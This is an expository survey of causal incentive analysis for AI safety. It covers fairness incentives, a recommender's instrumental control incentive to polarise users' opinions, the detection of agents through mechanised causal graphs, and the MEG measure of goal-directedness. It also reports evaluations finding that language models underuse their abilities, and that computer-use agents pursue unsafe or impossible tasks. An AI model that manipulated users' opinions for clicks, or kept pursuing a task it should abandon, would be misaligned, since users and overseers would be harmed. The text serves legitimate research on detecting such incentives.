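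The university could hide the high school from the predictor. This removes the only path from race to the prediction, so neither attribute can have a response incentive. It also removes the only useful input, so in this diagram the predictor could do no better than predicting the same grade for every applicant. A real university would look for other inputs, and each would need the same check.

Race has no value of information while the predictor can see the high school, because the school already conveys everything that race could reveal about the grade. If the school is hidden, race may become valuable, and an optimal predictor might then use a new input that correlates with race. Everitt and colleagues suggest checking value of information to catch such problems early.

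### Unfair predictions from fair labels

Counterfactual fairness concerns what would have happened to the same person. Ashurst, Carey and colleagues (2022), in *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions*, compare group averages instead. They ask whether a predictor widens a gap between groups beyond the gap in its training labels. For a label $Y$, a prediction $\hat{Y}$ and groups $a_0$ and $a_1$, the gap in the labels is

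$$ATV(Y) = \mathbb{E}(Y \mid A = a_1) - \mathbb{E}(Y \mid A = a_0),$$

and the *introduced total variation* is $|ATV(\hat{Y})| - |ATV(Y)|$.

One example is a model that predicts who will pass a hiring test. Its only input is whether an applicant studied maths or statistics. Among the men, 80% studied maths and 20% statistics, and among the women the proportions are reversed. Maths graduates pass 51% of the time and statistics graduates 49%, so the pass rates of men and women differ by only 1.2 percentage points.

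If training penalises the squared error, the best predictor outputs 0.51 for maths and 0.49 for statistics, which reproduces the gap of 0.012 in the labels. If training only counts right and wrong answers, the best predictor passes every maths graduate and fails every statistics graduate. The predicted gap between men and women is then 0.6, so the predictor has introduced 0.588 of unfairness.

Ashurst and colleagues prove that a graph permits an incentive for introduced total variation exactly when some requisite input is not d-separated from the sensitive attribute. Many ordinary training setups meet this condition. It can hold even when the labels don't differ between groups, as in one of the paper's examples.

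For loss functions such as squared error, there is a remedy that may seem perverse: give the predictor the sensitive attribute. The optimal prediction under these losses is the expected label given the inputs. If $\mathbf{F}$ stands for the other inputs, then the average prediction for a group $a$ is

$$\mathbb{E}(\hat{Y} \mid a) = \mathbb{E}\big(\mathbb{E}(Y \mid \mathbf{F}, a) \mid a\big) = \mathbb{E}(Y \mid a).$$

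When the predictor is given the sensitive attribute, each group's average prediction equals its average label, so the predictor adds no gap beyond the one already in the labels. Without the attribute, it may not be able to separate an input's relation to the label from its relation to the group. Adding the attribute does not fix the hiring model that is scored only on whether its predictions are right or wrong. Once the degree is known, gender does not help predict who will pass, so the best predictor still predicts that every statistics graduate will fail.

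This remedy can conflict with counterfactual fairness. If the university hid the high school and gave the predictor race instead, training on squared error would introduce no additional gap between racial groups, but an optimal predictor might have to respond to race. The diagram can show this conflict, but the university has to choose between the two standards.

### The recommender with numbers

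A small numerical model of the recommender shows how far a control incentive can be from manipulation. Let $D = 1$ if it shows a polarising post and $D = 0$ if it shows a neutral one. The user's opinion copies the post, so $O = D$, and the expected number of clicks is

$$U = 0.3 + 0.4 \cdot O - 0.1 \cdot D.$$

Users slightly dislike polarising posts, which reduces clicks by 0.1, but they click more once their opinions have changed. A polarising post gets 0.6 clicks and a neutral one gets 0.3, so the best policy is to polarise. To test for an instrumental control incentive, we keep the polarising post but give the user the opinion that a neutral post would have produced. Clicks fall from 0.6 to $0.3 - 0.1 = 0.2$, so there is an instrumental control incentive on opinion, and the recommender acts on it.

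Now suppose opinions affect clicks much less, so that 0.05 replaces 0.4. A polarising post gets 0.25 clicks and a neutral one still gets 0.3, so the recommender shows the neutral post and doesn't change the user's opinion. But clicks would rise to 0.35 if the user saw the neutral post while holding the opinion a polarising post would have produced, so the definition still gives an instrumental control incentive. The recommender would get more clicks by changing the user's opinion if it could do so without showing the post users dislike.

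Other values for the effect of opinion on clicks give further cases:

| Effect of opinion on clicks | Best post | Clicks | Clicks with the other post's opinion | Control incentive on opinion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | polarising | 0.6 | 0.2 | yes |
| 0.05 | neutral | 0.3 | 0.35 | yes |
| 0 | neutral | 0.3 | 0.3 | no |
| −0.2 | neutral | 0.3 | 0.1 | yes |

All four models fit the same diagram. The criterion allows a control incentive in each, but there is none when the effect is 0. When the effect is −0.2, the recommender loses clicks if users become polarised, so it has an incentive to keep their opinions as they are. Reading "control incentive" as "will manipulate" would be correct only for the first row.

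### Presence without strength

Everitt and colleagues acknowledged that a graph cannot show how strong an incentive is. Carey's thesis adds that much of the behaviour that matters for safety depends on exactly how one variable responds to another. In the recommender example, the polarising post is the better choice only if its indirect benefit through opinion exceeds its direct loss of 0.1, and the arrows in the diagram don't show whether it does.

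One reply is that the definitions contain a measure of size, even though the criteria don't use it. The difference between the two click columns is 0.4 in the first row and 0.05 in the second, which matches the effect of opinion. This difference is called a *natural indirect effect* in causal statistics. An analyst with a full SCIM can calculate it, and can also calculate the optimal policy directly. But Carey notes that someone with plenty of experimental data might measure the safety or fairness property directly and not need incentive criteria. The criteria are most useful to an expert who knows which variables influence which others, but not by how much.

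The objection applies only when the graph permits an incentive. If the graph rules one out, no choice of parameters can create it. The criteria therefore work well for checking whether a redesign has removed an incentive, but they are poorly suited to ranking the strength of those that remain. Carey himself recommends starting from a particular safety problem and using incentive concepts where they help, rather than developing the concepts first and then looking for applications.

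### Counterfactuals that no experiment can settle

Carey's other objection is to the definitions. The instrumental control incentive relies on a nested counterfactual, and response and impact incentives also compare what happens with what would have happened otherwise. Statisticians call such quantities *cross-world* because they combine outcomes that cannot occur together. Identifying them requires assumptions that experiments cannot test, even in principle.

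Suppose experiments show that 90% of users become angry after a polarising post and 10% after a neutral one. It may be that 90% of users are angered only by polarising posts and the other 10% only by neutral ones, or that 80% are angered only by polarising posts, 10% are always angry and 10% never are. Both accounts predict the same result for every experiment that shows each user one post. But the first implies that none of the users who were angry after a polarising post would have been angry after a neutral one, while the second implies that one in nine would have been. Showing each user both posts doesn't help, since the first post may change how the user reacts to the second. Carey makes a similar point with a garden sprinkler and the health of the grass.

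The instrumental control incentive requires only an average, which is easier to obtain. One experiment could measure users' opinions after the alternative post, and another could measure clicks for each combination of post and opinion. Combining the results gives the right average if the opinion a user would have held after one post is unrelated to how that user, holding any given opinion, would click after the other. A SCIM assumes this by making the random terms independent. To check this assumption, an experimenter would have to observe the same user's first reaction to both posts.

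Carey offers several replies. When the graph rules out an incentive, nobody needs to estimate a cross-world quantity, so the objection does little harm to the criteria. When the size of an incentive matters, data can often at least place bounds on such quantities. Additional assumptions can also help. Carroll and co-authors showed in 2022 that, under one set of assumptions, a platform could use gradual changes in users' behaviour to infer what they would click if their preferences had not shifted. One could also redefine some incentives. For example, the definition of an impact incentive could compare the overall distribution of opinions under two policies instead of comparing each user with a counterfactual self. An ordinary experiment can measure both distributions.

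If the diagram is right, these replies don't undermine claims that an incentive is absent. Estimates of an incentive's strength are less secure because they depend on an independence assumption as well as on data.

### Several decisions

Many AI systems make more than one decision, and an incentive at one decision can depend on the policy at another. Carey's example is a lock that opens on the combination 9, 9. If the agent sets the first digit to 9, it has an instrumental control incentive on the second, because only a 9 will open the lock. If it sets the first digit to 8, it has no such incentive, because the lock stays shut whatever the second digit is.

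When a diagram has several decisions, the analyst has to specify which policies at the other decisions an incentive claim covers. An incentive might exist at one decision under every optimal policy for the others, under some optimal policy, under every policy, or under at least one policy, optimal or not. To rule out all four versions, the analyst can treat every other decision as a chance node and apply the single-decision criterion. If the criterion rules out a response, control or impact incentive, no policy at the other decisions can create one.

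For value of information, van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, go further. A diagram is *soluble* if there is an order of the decisions in which the agent can always choose well without knowing which rules it followed earlier. Formally, give each decision $D^i$ an extra parent $\Pi^i$ that stands for its decision rule. The diagram is soluble if, for some order and every $i$,

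$$\Pi^{<i} \perp \mathbf{U}(D^i) \mid \{D^i\} \cup \mathbf{Pa}(D^i),$$

where $\Pi^{<i}$ contains the rules for earlier decisions and $\mathbf{U}(D^i)$ contains the utilities downstream of $D^i$.

A recommender might pick one post in the morning and another in the evening. The diagram is soluble if the recommender still remembers in the evening everything it saw and did that morning. It can also be soluble if the recommender forgets the morning, as long as nothing it forgot is relevant to the evening's clicks. If the evening's clicks depend on both posts and the recommender cannot recall the first, the diagram is insoluble.

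For soluble diagrams, the analyst deletes nonrequisite information links one at a time. Deleting one link can make another nonrequisite, so the analyst continues until no nonrequisite links are left. Nilsson and Lauritzen showed in 2000 that the order of deletion doesn't matter and that the deleted links have no value. Van Merwijk and colleagues proved the converse, that if a link from a chance node remains, its information has positive value in some model with that graph.

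The single-decision proof fails here because a later decision can make an earlier one unnecessary. Suppose an agent sees a coin and sends a one-bit message, then makes a second decision after seeing both the coin and the message. If the agent earns a point when its second decision matches the coin, it can read the coin at that stage, so it didn't need to see the coin when sending the message.

In the new proof, the message serves a purpose that the final decision can't. Two hidden random bits are numbered 0 and 1, and the message determines which one the agent will see. The final decision consists of a number and a guess at the hidden bit with that number. The agent earns one point if the number matches the coin and another if the guess is right. It can be certain of both points only if its message was the coin's value. It can therefore earn 2 points if it sees the coin before sending the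 message, but at most 1.75 on average if it doesn't.

The theorem does not cover links from past decisions. If a decision affects utility both directly and through a later decision, the deletion process keeps the link between the two decisions. But the agent can fix the earlier decision at its best value in advance, so it does not need to observe that decision when making the later one.

In insoluble diagrams, however, remembering a past decision can be essential. Suppose an agent sees how a coin landed and writes a note, then later has to report the result after seeing only the note. It scores 1 on average with the note and 0.5 without it. Carey's thesis uses a similar case to show what the earlier criteria could not settle.

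The strongest known criterion for insoluble diagrams, due to Lee and Bareinboim, rules out materiality when several conditions hold. In *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems*, Carey, Lee and Evans (2024) prove that some of these conditions are necessary, meaning that materiality is possible when they fail. As of July 2024, they had not settled whether the remaining conditions are necessary. One obstacle is that an agent can sometimes encode the information from an observation across two other decisions and recover it later by comparing them. The agent then doesn't need the observation in the model meant to prove it material. For now, an analyst can trust the criterion when it rules out an observation's value, but cannot always tell whether an observation it doesn't rule out could be valuable.

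## Testing whether a system contains an agent, and how goal-directed it is

Every incentive criterion starts from a diagram in which somebody has labelled one node as the decision and another as the utility. If the labels are wrong, the incentives inferred from the diagram may be wrong too. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton and colleagues describe experiments that could check the labels. The paper defines an agent as a system that would follow a different policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would set another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

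An earlier definition, proposed by Laurent Orseau and co-authors in 2018, calls a system an agent if its behaviour can be described more briefly by giving it an objective. This definition considers only what the system actually does, so a rock that is optimal by accident could count as an agent. It also fails for very simple systems, such as one that only ever chooses between two options, because their behaviour already has such a short description that no objective could shorten it. Kenton and colleagues avoid both problems by asking what the system would do if things were different.

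### Mechanism nodes

A *mechanised causal graph* adds nodes to a CID for the rules that produce its variables, so it can represent a change in how actions affect the world, which an ordinary CID can't. Each variable $V$ gets a mechanism node $\tilde{V}$, which stands for the rule that produces $V$ and has an arrow into $V$. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's decision rule. An arrow from $\tilde{X}$ to $\tilde{D}$ means that changing the rule for $X$ would change the rule for $D$. Mechanisms can form loops, unlike ordinary variables, because two agents may each adapt to the other's decision rule.

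Causal modelers often assume that mechanisms are independent. For example, air temperature depends on altitude in the same way in a mountainous country as in a flat one. An agent's policy breaks this assumption because it depends on what the agent's actions will cause. Kenton and colleagues use this dependence to detect agents.

Suppose a system faces the same situation in many rounds and learns only from earlier rounds. An experimenter changes a mechanism by changing a rule in every round, so the system can learn about the change and adapt. If the experimenter instead sets an ordinary variable in a single round after learning has finished, the system cannot adapt.

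Mechanised graphs are also used in decision theory. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor decides whether to put money in a box based on what it expects the agent to choose. The choice and the prediction are correlated, but the choice can't cause the prediction because it happens later. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) represents the agent's policy as a separate node, so that every arrow in the diagram can represent a causal relationship.

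### A mouse on ice

The main example in *Discovering Agents* is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right ($D$), but the floor is icy, so the mouse's new position ($X$) matches its choice with probability $p = 0.75$, and otherwise it slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability $q = 0.9$ and on the left otherwise. The utility ($U$) is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) call the three mechanisms the policy, the iciness and the cheese distribution in their summary of the work, *Discovering when an agent is present in a system*.

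If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese either by moving right when the cheese is there or by slipping left when the cheese is on the left:

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.7.$$

If it chooses left, its chance is $(1-p)q + p(1-q) = 0.225 + 0.075 = 0.3$. The best policy is therefore to go right.

The experimenter next moves the cheese so that $q = 0.1$ and gives the mouse enough rounds to notice. Going right now succeeds 30% of the time and going left 70%, so the mouse's policy changes from right to left. This reveals an arrow from $\tilde{U}$ to $\tilde{D}$. The experimenter then puts the cheese back and changes the ice instead. If $p$ falls to 0.25, the mouse usually slides the wrong way, so it does best by choosing left to end up on the right. Its policy again changes from right to left, which reveals an arrow from $\tilde{X}$ to $\tilde{D}$.

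An experimenter who tried only small changes to $p$ would miss the arrow. If $p$ falls only to 0.6, going right still succeeds 58% of the time, so the mouse has no reason to change its policy.

Both arrows show that the mouse adapts, but not whether it wants the cheese or the right-hand square. To find out, the experimenter can break the link between position and cheese, for example by giving the mouse cheese half the time, regardless of where it ends up. The mouse then has no reason to respond to changes in the ice, so position mattered only as a way of getting cheese. The arrow from $\tilde{U}$ doesn't need this test because nothing in the diagram is downstream of the cheese.

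Kenton and colleagues call an arrow from $\tilde{W}$ to $\tilde{V}$ *terminal* if it meets two conditions:

- $\tilde{V}$ still responds to $\tilde{W}$ after the experimenter has stopped $W$ from affecting the variables it points to;
- $\tilde{V}$ no longer responds to $\tilde{W}$ once the experimenter has stopped $V$ from affecting the variables it points to.

The first condition picks out variables that matter for their own sake. The second requires that $V$ adapts because of its effects. If the mouse's choice did not affect its position, the mouse would have no reason to care where the cheese was. The arrow from $\tilde{U}$ to $\tilde{D}$ is therefore terminal, and the arrow from $\tilde{X}$ to $\tilde{D}$ is not.

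### From experiments to a diagram

Algorithm 1 in the paper turns experimental results into a mechanised graph:

1. Take any two variables $W$ and $V$, counting mechanisms as variables. Hold all the others fixed and vary $W$. If the distribution of $V$ changes for any setting of the others, draw an arrow from $W$ to $V$. Do this for every pair in both directions.
2. Check that each ordinary variable has exactly one mechanism pointing to it, and that no ordinary variable points to a mechanism. If either check fails, stop and report an error.
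3. For each arrow between mechanisms, cut the effects of $W$ and then the effects of $V$, as in the two conditions above, and label the arrow terminal if it passes both tests.

Algorithm 2 turns this graph into an influence diagram. If a terminal arrow runs from $\tilde{W}$ to $\tilde{V}$, the algorithm marks $V$ as a decision and $W$ as a utility. The other ordinary variables become chance nodes. Decisions and utilities belong to the same agent if terminal arrows connect them, directly or indirectly. In the mouse example, the only terminal arrow runs from $\tilde{U}$ to $\tilde{D}$, so the algorithm finds one agent with decision $D$ and utility $U$, and the position $X$ becomes a chance node. If a system has no arrows between mechanisms, the algorithm finds no agents and returns an ordinary causal graph.

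Algorithm 3 works in the other direction, deriving the arrows between mechanisms that a finished influence diagram implies. An analyst can then ask, for each arrow, whether the policy would change if the mechanism it starts from changed. This may expose a mistake in the diagram without any experiment.

Kenton and colleagues prove that Algorithms 1 and 2 together recover the correct diagram under five assumptions:

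- **Separate agents.** Directed paths from decisions to utilities link all of an agent's decisions and utilities into one group, and never link them to another agent's.
- **Optimal play.** After any change to the mechanisms, every agent does the best it can in every situation, given what the others do.
- **Consistent tie-breaking.** An agent with several equally good rules always picks the same one, so it never changes its policy without a reason.
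- **No imitators.** Only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal arrows.
- **Full control.** The experimenter can replace the rule for any variable with any deterministic function of its direct causes.

The proof uses the last assumption to build a test for each decision. The experimenter takes a path from the decision to the utility and makes each variable on it copy the one before, so the agent earns 1 by choosing 1. Reversing the last copying rule makes 0 the better choice. An optimal agent must then switch to 0, which reveals the terminal arrow.

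These are strong assumptions. Real learners often fail to find the best policy, and an experimenter can't make a person's opinions respond to posts according to an arbitrary rule. Algorithm 2 can still find decisions under weaker conditions. The graph must include the utility or a variable on a causal path to it, and the experimenter must be able to make at least one change that alters the best policy and that the system can respond to. But without the full set of assumptions, the algorithm may also label variables as decisions when they are not.

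Kenton and colleagues describe two cases where the first assumption fails. In CIRL, the person and the robot share a utility, so the algorithm assigns all their decisions to a single agent. In the other, one agent's decision helps it only because a second agent adapts to its policy. No directed path runs from that decision to the agent's own utility, so the algorithm labels both the decision and the utility as chance nodes. In both cases, they consider the mechanised graph correct and attribute the error to the step that converts it.

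### Two diagrams that misled

The recommender rewarded for predicted clicks shows why mechanisms matter. Its ordinary diagram has no arrows between rules, so it can't show whether the platform trained the click predictor on past clicks. If the platform did, a change in how people react to posts would change the predictor, and the recommender would learn to choose different posts. The mechanised graph then has a path from the rule for later opinions, through the rule for predicted clicks, to the policy. Kenton and colleagues interpret this path as goal-directed influence on users, because the recommender adapts to the way its posts change them. If the predictor instead estimates how the original user would respond, the path disappears.

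The actor-critic design that Paul Christiano used to challenge incentive analysis has a different problem. In a one-step version, the critic produces a list $Q$ of the reward it expects from each action. The actor picks an action $A$, which affects the state $S$, and the state determines the reward $R$. The actor's utility is the critic's score for the chosen action, $Y = Q(A)$. The critic's utility is $W = -(R - Y)^2$, which is highest when its prediction is correct.

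If someone changes how actions affect the state, the critic has to change its predictions, so there is an arrow from $\tilde{S}$ to $\tilde{Q}$. There is no arrow from $\tilde{S}$ to $\tilde{A}$, because an actor that follows the critic's scores does not need to change while the critic's rule stays fixed. The actor responds to the state only through the critic. Terminal arrows run from $\tilde{Y}$ to $\tilde{A}$ and from $\tilde{W}$ to $\tilde{Q}$, so the algorithm finds two agents. Christiano's diagram left out the actor's decision and therefore the system's influence on its environment.

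Kenton and colleagues reached both corrections by working out what each part of the system would do if a rule changed, without running an experiment.

### Thermostats and frozen policies

Suppose an engineer rewires a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat still switches the heater on when the room is cold, so by this definition the thermostat is not an agent. But if its designers had known about the change, they would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and the process that designed it together count as an agent.

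For the same reason, Kenton and colleagues treat the training process, rather than the finished policy, as the agent in most reinforcement learning systems. They accept that having to consider how a system was created may seem inconvenient, but they see it as an insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

The boundary is less clear for policies that observe their surroundings. A mouse-like program that always goes left can't adapt when the cheese moves, but one that sees the cheese and walks towards it will end up on the correct side even though its parameters are frozen. A language model can even read that the rules of a game have changed, work out the consequences and act differently without further training.

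Whether such a system counts as an agent depends on what the analyst treats as the policy and what as its inputs, which the definition doesn't specify. If the policy is the fixed function from everything the model reads to everything it does, nothing adapts. But the analyst could instead treat the policy as the strategy the model forms after reading the rules. That strategy adapts readily, and the frozen parameters are part of the process that produces it.

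### Can anyone run the experiment?

Some critics object that many mechanisms are impossible to change, such as the rule by which a population's opinions respond to what it reads. If we know such a rule only from the behaviour it is meant to explain, the mechanism node may represent the modeller's belief about the world and not a part of the world. The arrow should then run from the behaviour to the belief. This objection has some force when the algorithms are used on data about people, but much less when they are used on software, because an engineer can edit the environment and train the system again.

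A second difficulty is deciding which variables are mechanisms. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a mouse that sees whether the cheese is on the left or the right and then moves. One can draw the cheese's location as an ordinary variable that the mouse observes, or as a mechanism to which its policy adapts. The algorithm finds an agent only in the second drawing, though both describe essentially the same causal model. This criticism carries extra weight because MacDermott and Everitt also co-wrote *Discovering Agents*.

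The best answer is in that paper's appendix, which derives the mechanisms from repeated play. Suppose a program repeatedly picks a slot machine and receives a payout. The payout rule affects what the program earns in one round, which affects how it chooses in the next. If we remove the first round's choice and payout from the graph, the path through them becomes a direct arrow from the payout rule to the later policy. Merging the two rounds then gives a mechanised graph with an arrow from the payout rule to the policy. The mechanisms are whatever carries over between rounds, so the analyst has to identify only the ordinary variables. But this works only if policies stay fixed within a round, and a person, or a language model that reasons as it goes, may change its whole approach after one surprising event.

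The ordinary variables can be hard to identify too. Suppose a researcher models a virtual world as a grid of locations, with one variable for what each location contains. An agent that walks across the world has no variable of its own, because its location changes. The algorithm might mark every location as a decision, or none of them. To find the agent, the researcher would need variables that follow it, but choosing those variables already requires knowing roughly where the agent is.

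Kenton and colleagues show how much the choice of variables matters using the example of a designer who draws a blueprint for a thermometer, which someone then builds. If the graph includes the blueprint, the thermometer and whether its readings are correct, the blueprint is the decision and correct readings are the utility. The thermometer becomes the decision if the blueprint is left out, or the utility if the readings are left out instead. Each answer makes sense for its own set of variables, but none should be treated as the definitive list of agents.

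The number of tests is a further obstacle. In the worst case, Algorithm 1 tests every ordered pair of variables under every setting of the others. Ten ordinary variables and their ten mechanisms make 380 ordered pairs. Even if each variable had only two values, each pair would have $2^{18}$ settings to try, or almost 100 million in total across all pairs. Faster methods exist, but they usually need more assumptions.

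Everitt has replied that automatic discovery was never the purpose of CIDs. In his view, the experiment only needs to be possible in principle to give words such as "agent" and "incentive" a definite meaning and make the assumptions behind an argument explicit. The paper goes further and describes discovering agents from empirical data, but its main successes support his view. The recommender and actor-critic cases show that the definition can be used to catch mistakes in a diagram drawn by a person. They don't show that it could be used to find an unexpected agent inside a large system, which would be more valuable for safety and much harder.

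### Measuring goal-directedness

Algorithm 2 gives a yes-or-no answer. It labels a variable a decision if the variable's mechanism responds in the right way, however slightly, to even one change. MacDermott and colleagues instead propose a graded measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG). MEG builds on Dennett's intentional stance and measures how much attributing a goal to a system helps to predict its behaviour.

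The calculation needs a prediction of how a system with a given goal would behave. Assuming perfect behaviour would be too strict, since a clumsy agent can have a goal too. For each level of expected utility that some policy can achieve, MacDermott and colleagues therefore take the most random policy that achieves it. This gives a range of model agents, from one that always does the worst thing, through one that acts at random, to one that always does the best thing. MEG is the score of whichever model agent best predicts the real system, compared with predicting that every option is equally likely:

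$$\mathrm{MEG}_{\mathcal{U}}(\pi) = \max_{\pi^{m}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi^{m}(D \mid \mathbf{Pa}^D) - \log \frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right].$$

Here $\pi$ is the system's actual policy, $\pi^m$ ranges over the model agents, and $|\mathrm{dom}(D)|$ is the number of options at decision $D$.

Take a single choice between a better and a worse option. Each model agent picks the better one with some probability $b$. If the real system picks it with probability $a$, the model's average log-probability is $a \ln b + (1-a)\ln(1-b)$, which is highest when $b = a$. Predicting a coin flip scores $\ln \frac{1}{2}$, so

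$$\mathrm{MEG} = a \ln a + (1-a)\ln(1-a) + \ln 2.$$

| How often the system picks the better option | MEG |
|---|---|
| always | 0.69 |
| 80% of the time | 0.19 |
| 70% of the time | 0.08 |
| 50% of the time | 0 |
| never | 0.69 |

MacDermott and colleagues calculate the scores for systems that pick the better option 100% and 80% of the time, and the formula gives the same values. The maximum score is $\ln 2$. A system that picks the better option 70% of the time scores only about an eighth of that, because its choices are still hard to predict.

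The system in the bottom row, which always picks the worse option, gets a positive score because it is as predictable as one that always picks the better option and is unlikely to be doing so by accident. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* notes that anyone who prefers a negative score for such a system can multiply MEG by $-1$ when the system does worse than chance.

MEG depends on a system's choices, not on luck. The mouse on the ice gets the cheese only 70% of the time, but it still scores the maximum of 0.69 if it always makes the correct choice.

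### Properties and limits of the measure

MacDermott and colleagues prove that rescaling a utility function or adding a constant to it doesn't change MEG. MEG is zero if the system can't affect the utility. The maximum MEG grows with the number of decisions, since a long series of good choices is stronger evidence of a goal than a single one. For ten independent two-way choices, the maximum is $10 \ln 2$, or about 6.9.

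Often nobody knows what goal a system might be pursuing. For example, an analyst may suspect that a recommender is trying to change its users but not know in which direction. The analyst can then choose target variables, such as users' opinions, and look for the utility function over them that best predicts the system's behaviour.

Finding evidence of a long-term goal doesn't always require looking far ahead. Suppose the state of the world tomorrow d-separates a system's decisions today from everything that happens next week. Then the system provably appears at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow's state as towards next week's. An evaluator could therefore find evidence of a long-term goal in the system's short-term effects, though not necessarily learn what the goal is.

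For Markov decision processes, "Measuring Goal-Directedness" gives an algorithm that adjusts a single number, the model agent's degree of rationality. The algorithm raises this number if the real policy earns more than the model agent and lowers it if the real policy earns less. A negative value means the model agent does worse than chance. When the utility function is unknown, a neural network represents it, and the algorithm adjusts the network as well.

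MEG was tested in CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid in which an agent has to reach a goal without stepping off a cliff while wind sometimes blows it towards the edge. Making a good policy more random moved its MEG towards zero. When the policy stayed optimal but the goal was enlarged from one square to two, MEG for the true reward fell from 37.8 to 21.4, because reaching an easier goal is weaker evidence that the agent is aiming for it. MEG for an unknown utility function barely changed, from 34.3 to 32.1, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal square and so appeared to be pursuing that square alone.

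With one goal square, the search over utility functions scored slightly lower than the true reward did. This search gives only a lower bound on goal-directedness, because a neural network may not find the utility function that predicts best. A low score could therefore mean that the search failed.

A more basic limit is that MEG covers only the situations in which someone has observed the system. A frozen program that always goes right scores 0.69 as long as the cheese is usually on the right. Moving the cheese would show that the program does not follow it, and this is the test Kenton and colleagues propose. MacDermott and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by measuring MEG after interventions, but leave this to future work.

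The score also depends heavily on the choice of target variables. Any deterministic policy is perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions, if taking exactly those actions counts as a goal, so MacDermott and colleagues say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces would not be very informative. If an evaluator leaves out the variable a system is pursuing, the system may get a low score. The researchers describe MEG as the evidence of goal-directedness that a set of variables provides, and warn that a lack of evidence doesn't show a lack of goals.

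Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One of their examples is a mouse in a maze without cheese. Every path is equally good for getting cheese, so wandering at random is indistinguishable from searching for it, and MEG gives every policy a score of zero. Rajcic and Søgaard object that zero is also the highest score available in this maze, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. This objection is weak if one reads MEG scores as evidence, because a maze without cheese provides no evidence about whether a mouse wants cheese.

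Rajcic and Søgaard's point about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or just something to eat. An experimenter can separate these by offering other foods, but there will always be a finer distinction that no experiment has tested. They add that the formalism assumes a single agent in an environment that doesn't react strategically. If two mice compete for the cheese, the optimal behavior for one depends on what the other does, and the calculations soon become intractable. They conclude that the score measures how well a formal model fits a system. MacDermott and colleagues could accept much of this, since they already say that the score depends on the variables. A MEG score is therefore informative only alongside the model and goal used to calculate it.

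### Do language models use the abilities they have?

A system that tries hard but lacks ability gets a low MEG score, because its behaviour looks partly random. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, wanted to separate effort from ability. They define goal-directedness as the extent to which a model uses its capabilities for the task it has been given:

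$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\text{actual performance} - \text{random performance}}{\text{performance with full use of capabilities} - \text{random performance}}.$$

A GD score of 1 means the model did as well as its abilities allow, and 0 means it did no better than chance. Suppose a model can tell which of two blocks is taller only 70% of the time, and it picks the taller block 70% of the time. Its GD is 1 because it did as well as it could, but its MEG is only 0.08.

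The difficulty is finding out what a model could do if it tried. Everitt and colleagues broke larger tasks into parts, measured the model on each part alone, and simulated how well it would do on the whole task if it performed each part as well as it had alone. They built the tasks in a text-based world of toy blocks between 5 and 10 cm tall. A model could measure a block as often as it liked, but each reading had a typical error of about 10%, so a good estimate needed several readings.

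There were four tasks. In *information gathering*, the model had to measure blocks and then build the tallest possible tower from two of them. In *cognitive effort*, it was given the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In *plan and execute*, it also had to build those towers, while the environment replaced 20% of its actions with random ones and sometimes interrupted it with an extract from Wikipedia. In the *combined* task, it had to do all this without being given the heights. Suppose random two-block towers average 15 cm, a model would average 17 cm if it fully used its measuring skill, and its towers average 16.5 cm. Its GD would be $(16.5 - 15)/(17 - 15) = 0.75$.

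In March and April 2025, the researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on tasks with three, four and five blocks, running each setting 30 times. Most of the models did not fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. They still seemed to fall somewhat short on information gathering and the combined task, but the margin was too small to be sure.

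The main reason was that the models measured too little. Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more readings, and then built a poor tower from the readings it had. The researchers found that longer conversations did not explain the drop.

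The models ranked in a similar order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something about the model as well as the task. The order was also broadly similar on a separate test of persistence, in which a tower kept falling and the model could either rebuild it or give up. Ability did not explain the ranking. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified tower, but did no better than other models when building was part of a larger plan, so they received lower scores.

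Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results on information gathering, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, its results stayed well below what its measured abilities predicted.

The test measures only pursuit of the goal in the prompt, so a low score may reflect pursuit of a different goal rather than a lack of effort. For example, developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, and taking one reading per block would serve that goal. The test also assumes that a model puts at least as much effort into a short exercise as into the same step of a longer task. If a model put more effort into the longer task, the researchers would underestimate its abilities and its GD could exceed 1.

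The researchers left out models that reason at length before answering, because these models often invented the environment's replies. No one appears to have published a repeat of the test on newer models, so the results are weak evidence of how fully current systems use their abilities.

### Later tests

Other researchers have since tested newer models for a related property. *Just Do It!?* (2025) measured "blind goal-directedness" in agents that operate a computer, which is the tendency to pursue a task even when it is unsafe, unreliable or impossible. On average, the agents showed this tendency 80.8% of the time. Claude Opus 4 had the lowest rate, at 63.3%, and GPT-5 was among the models at 84.4% or more. This is consistent with the findings of Everitt and colleagues, because a model can do careless work on a task and still keep pursuing it when it should stop.

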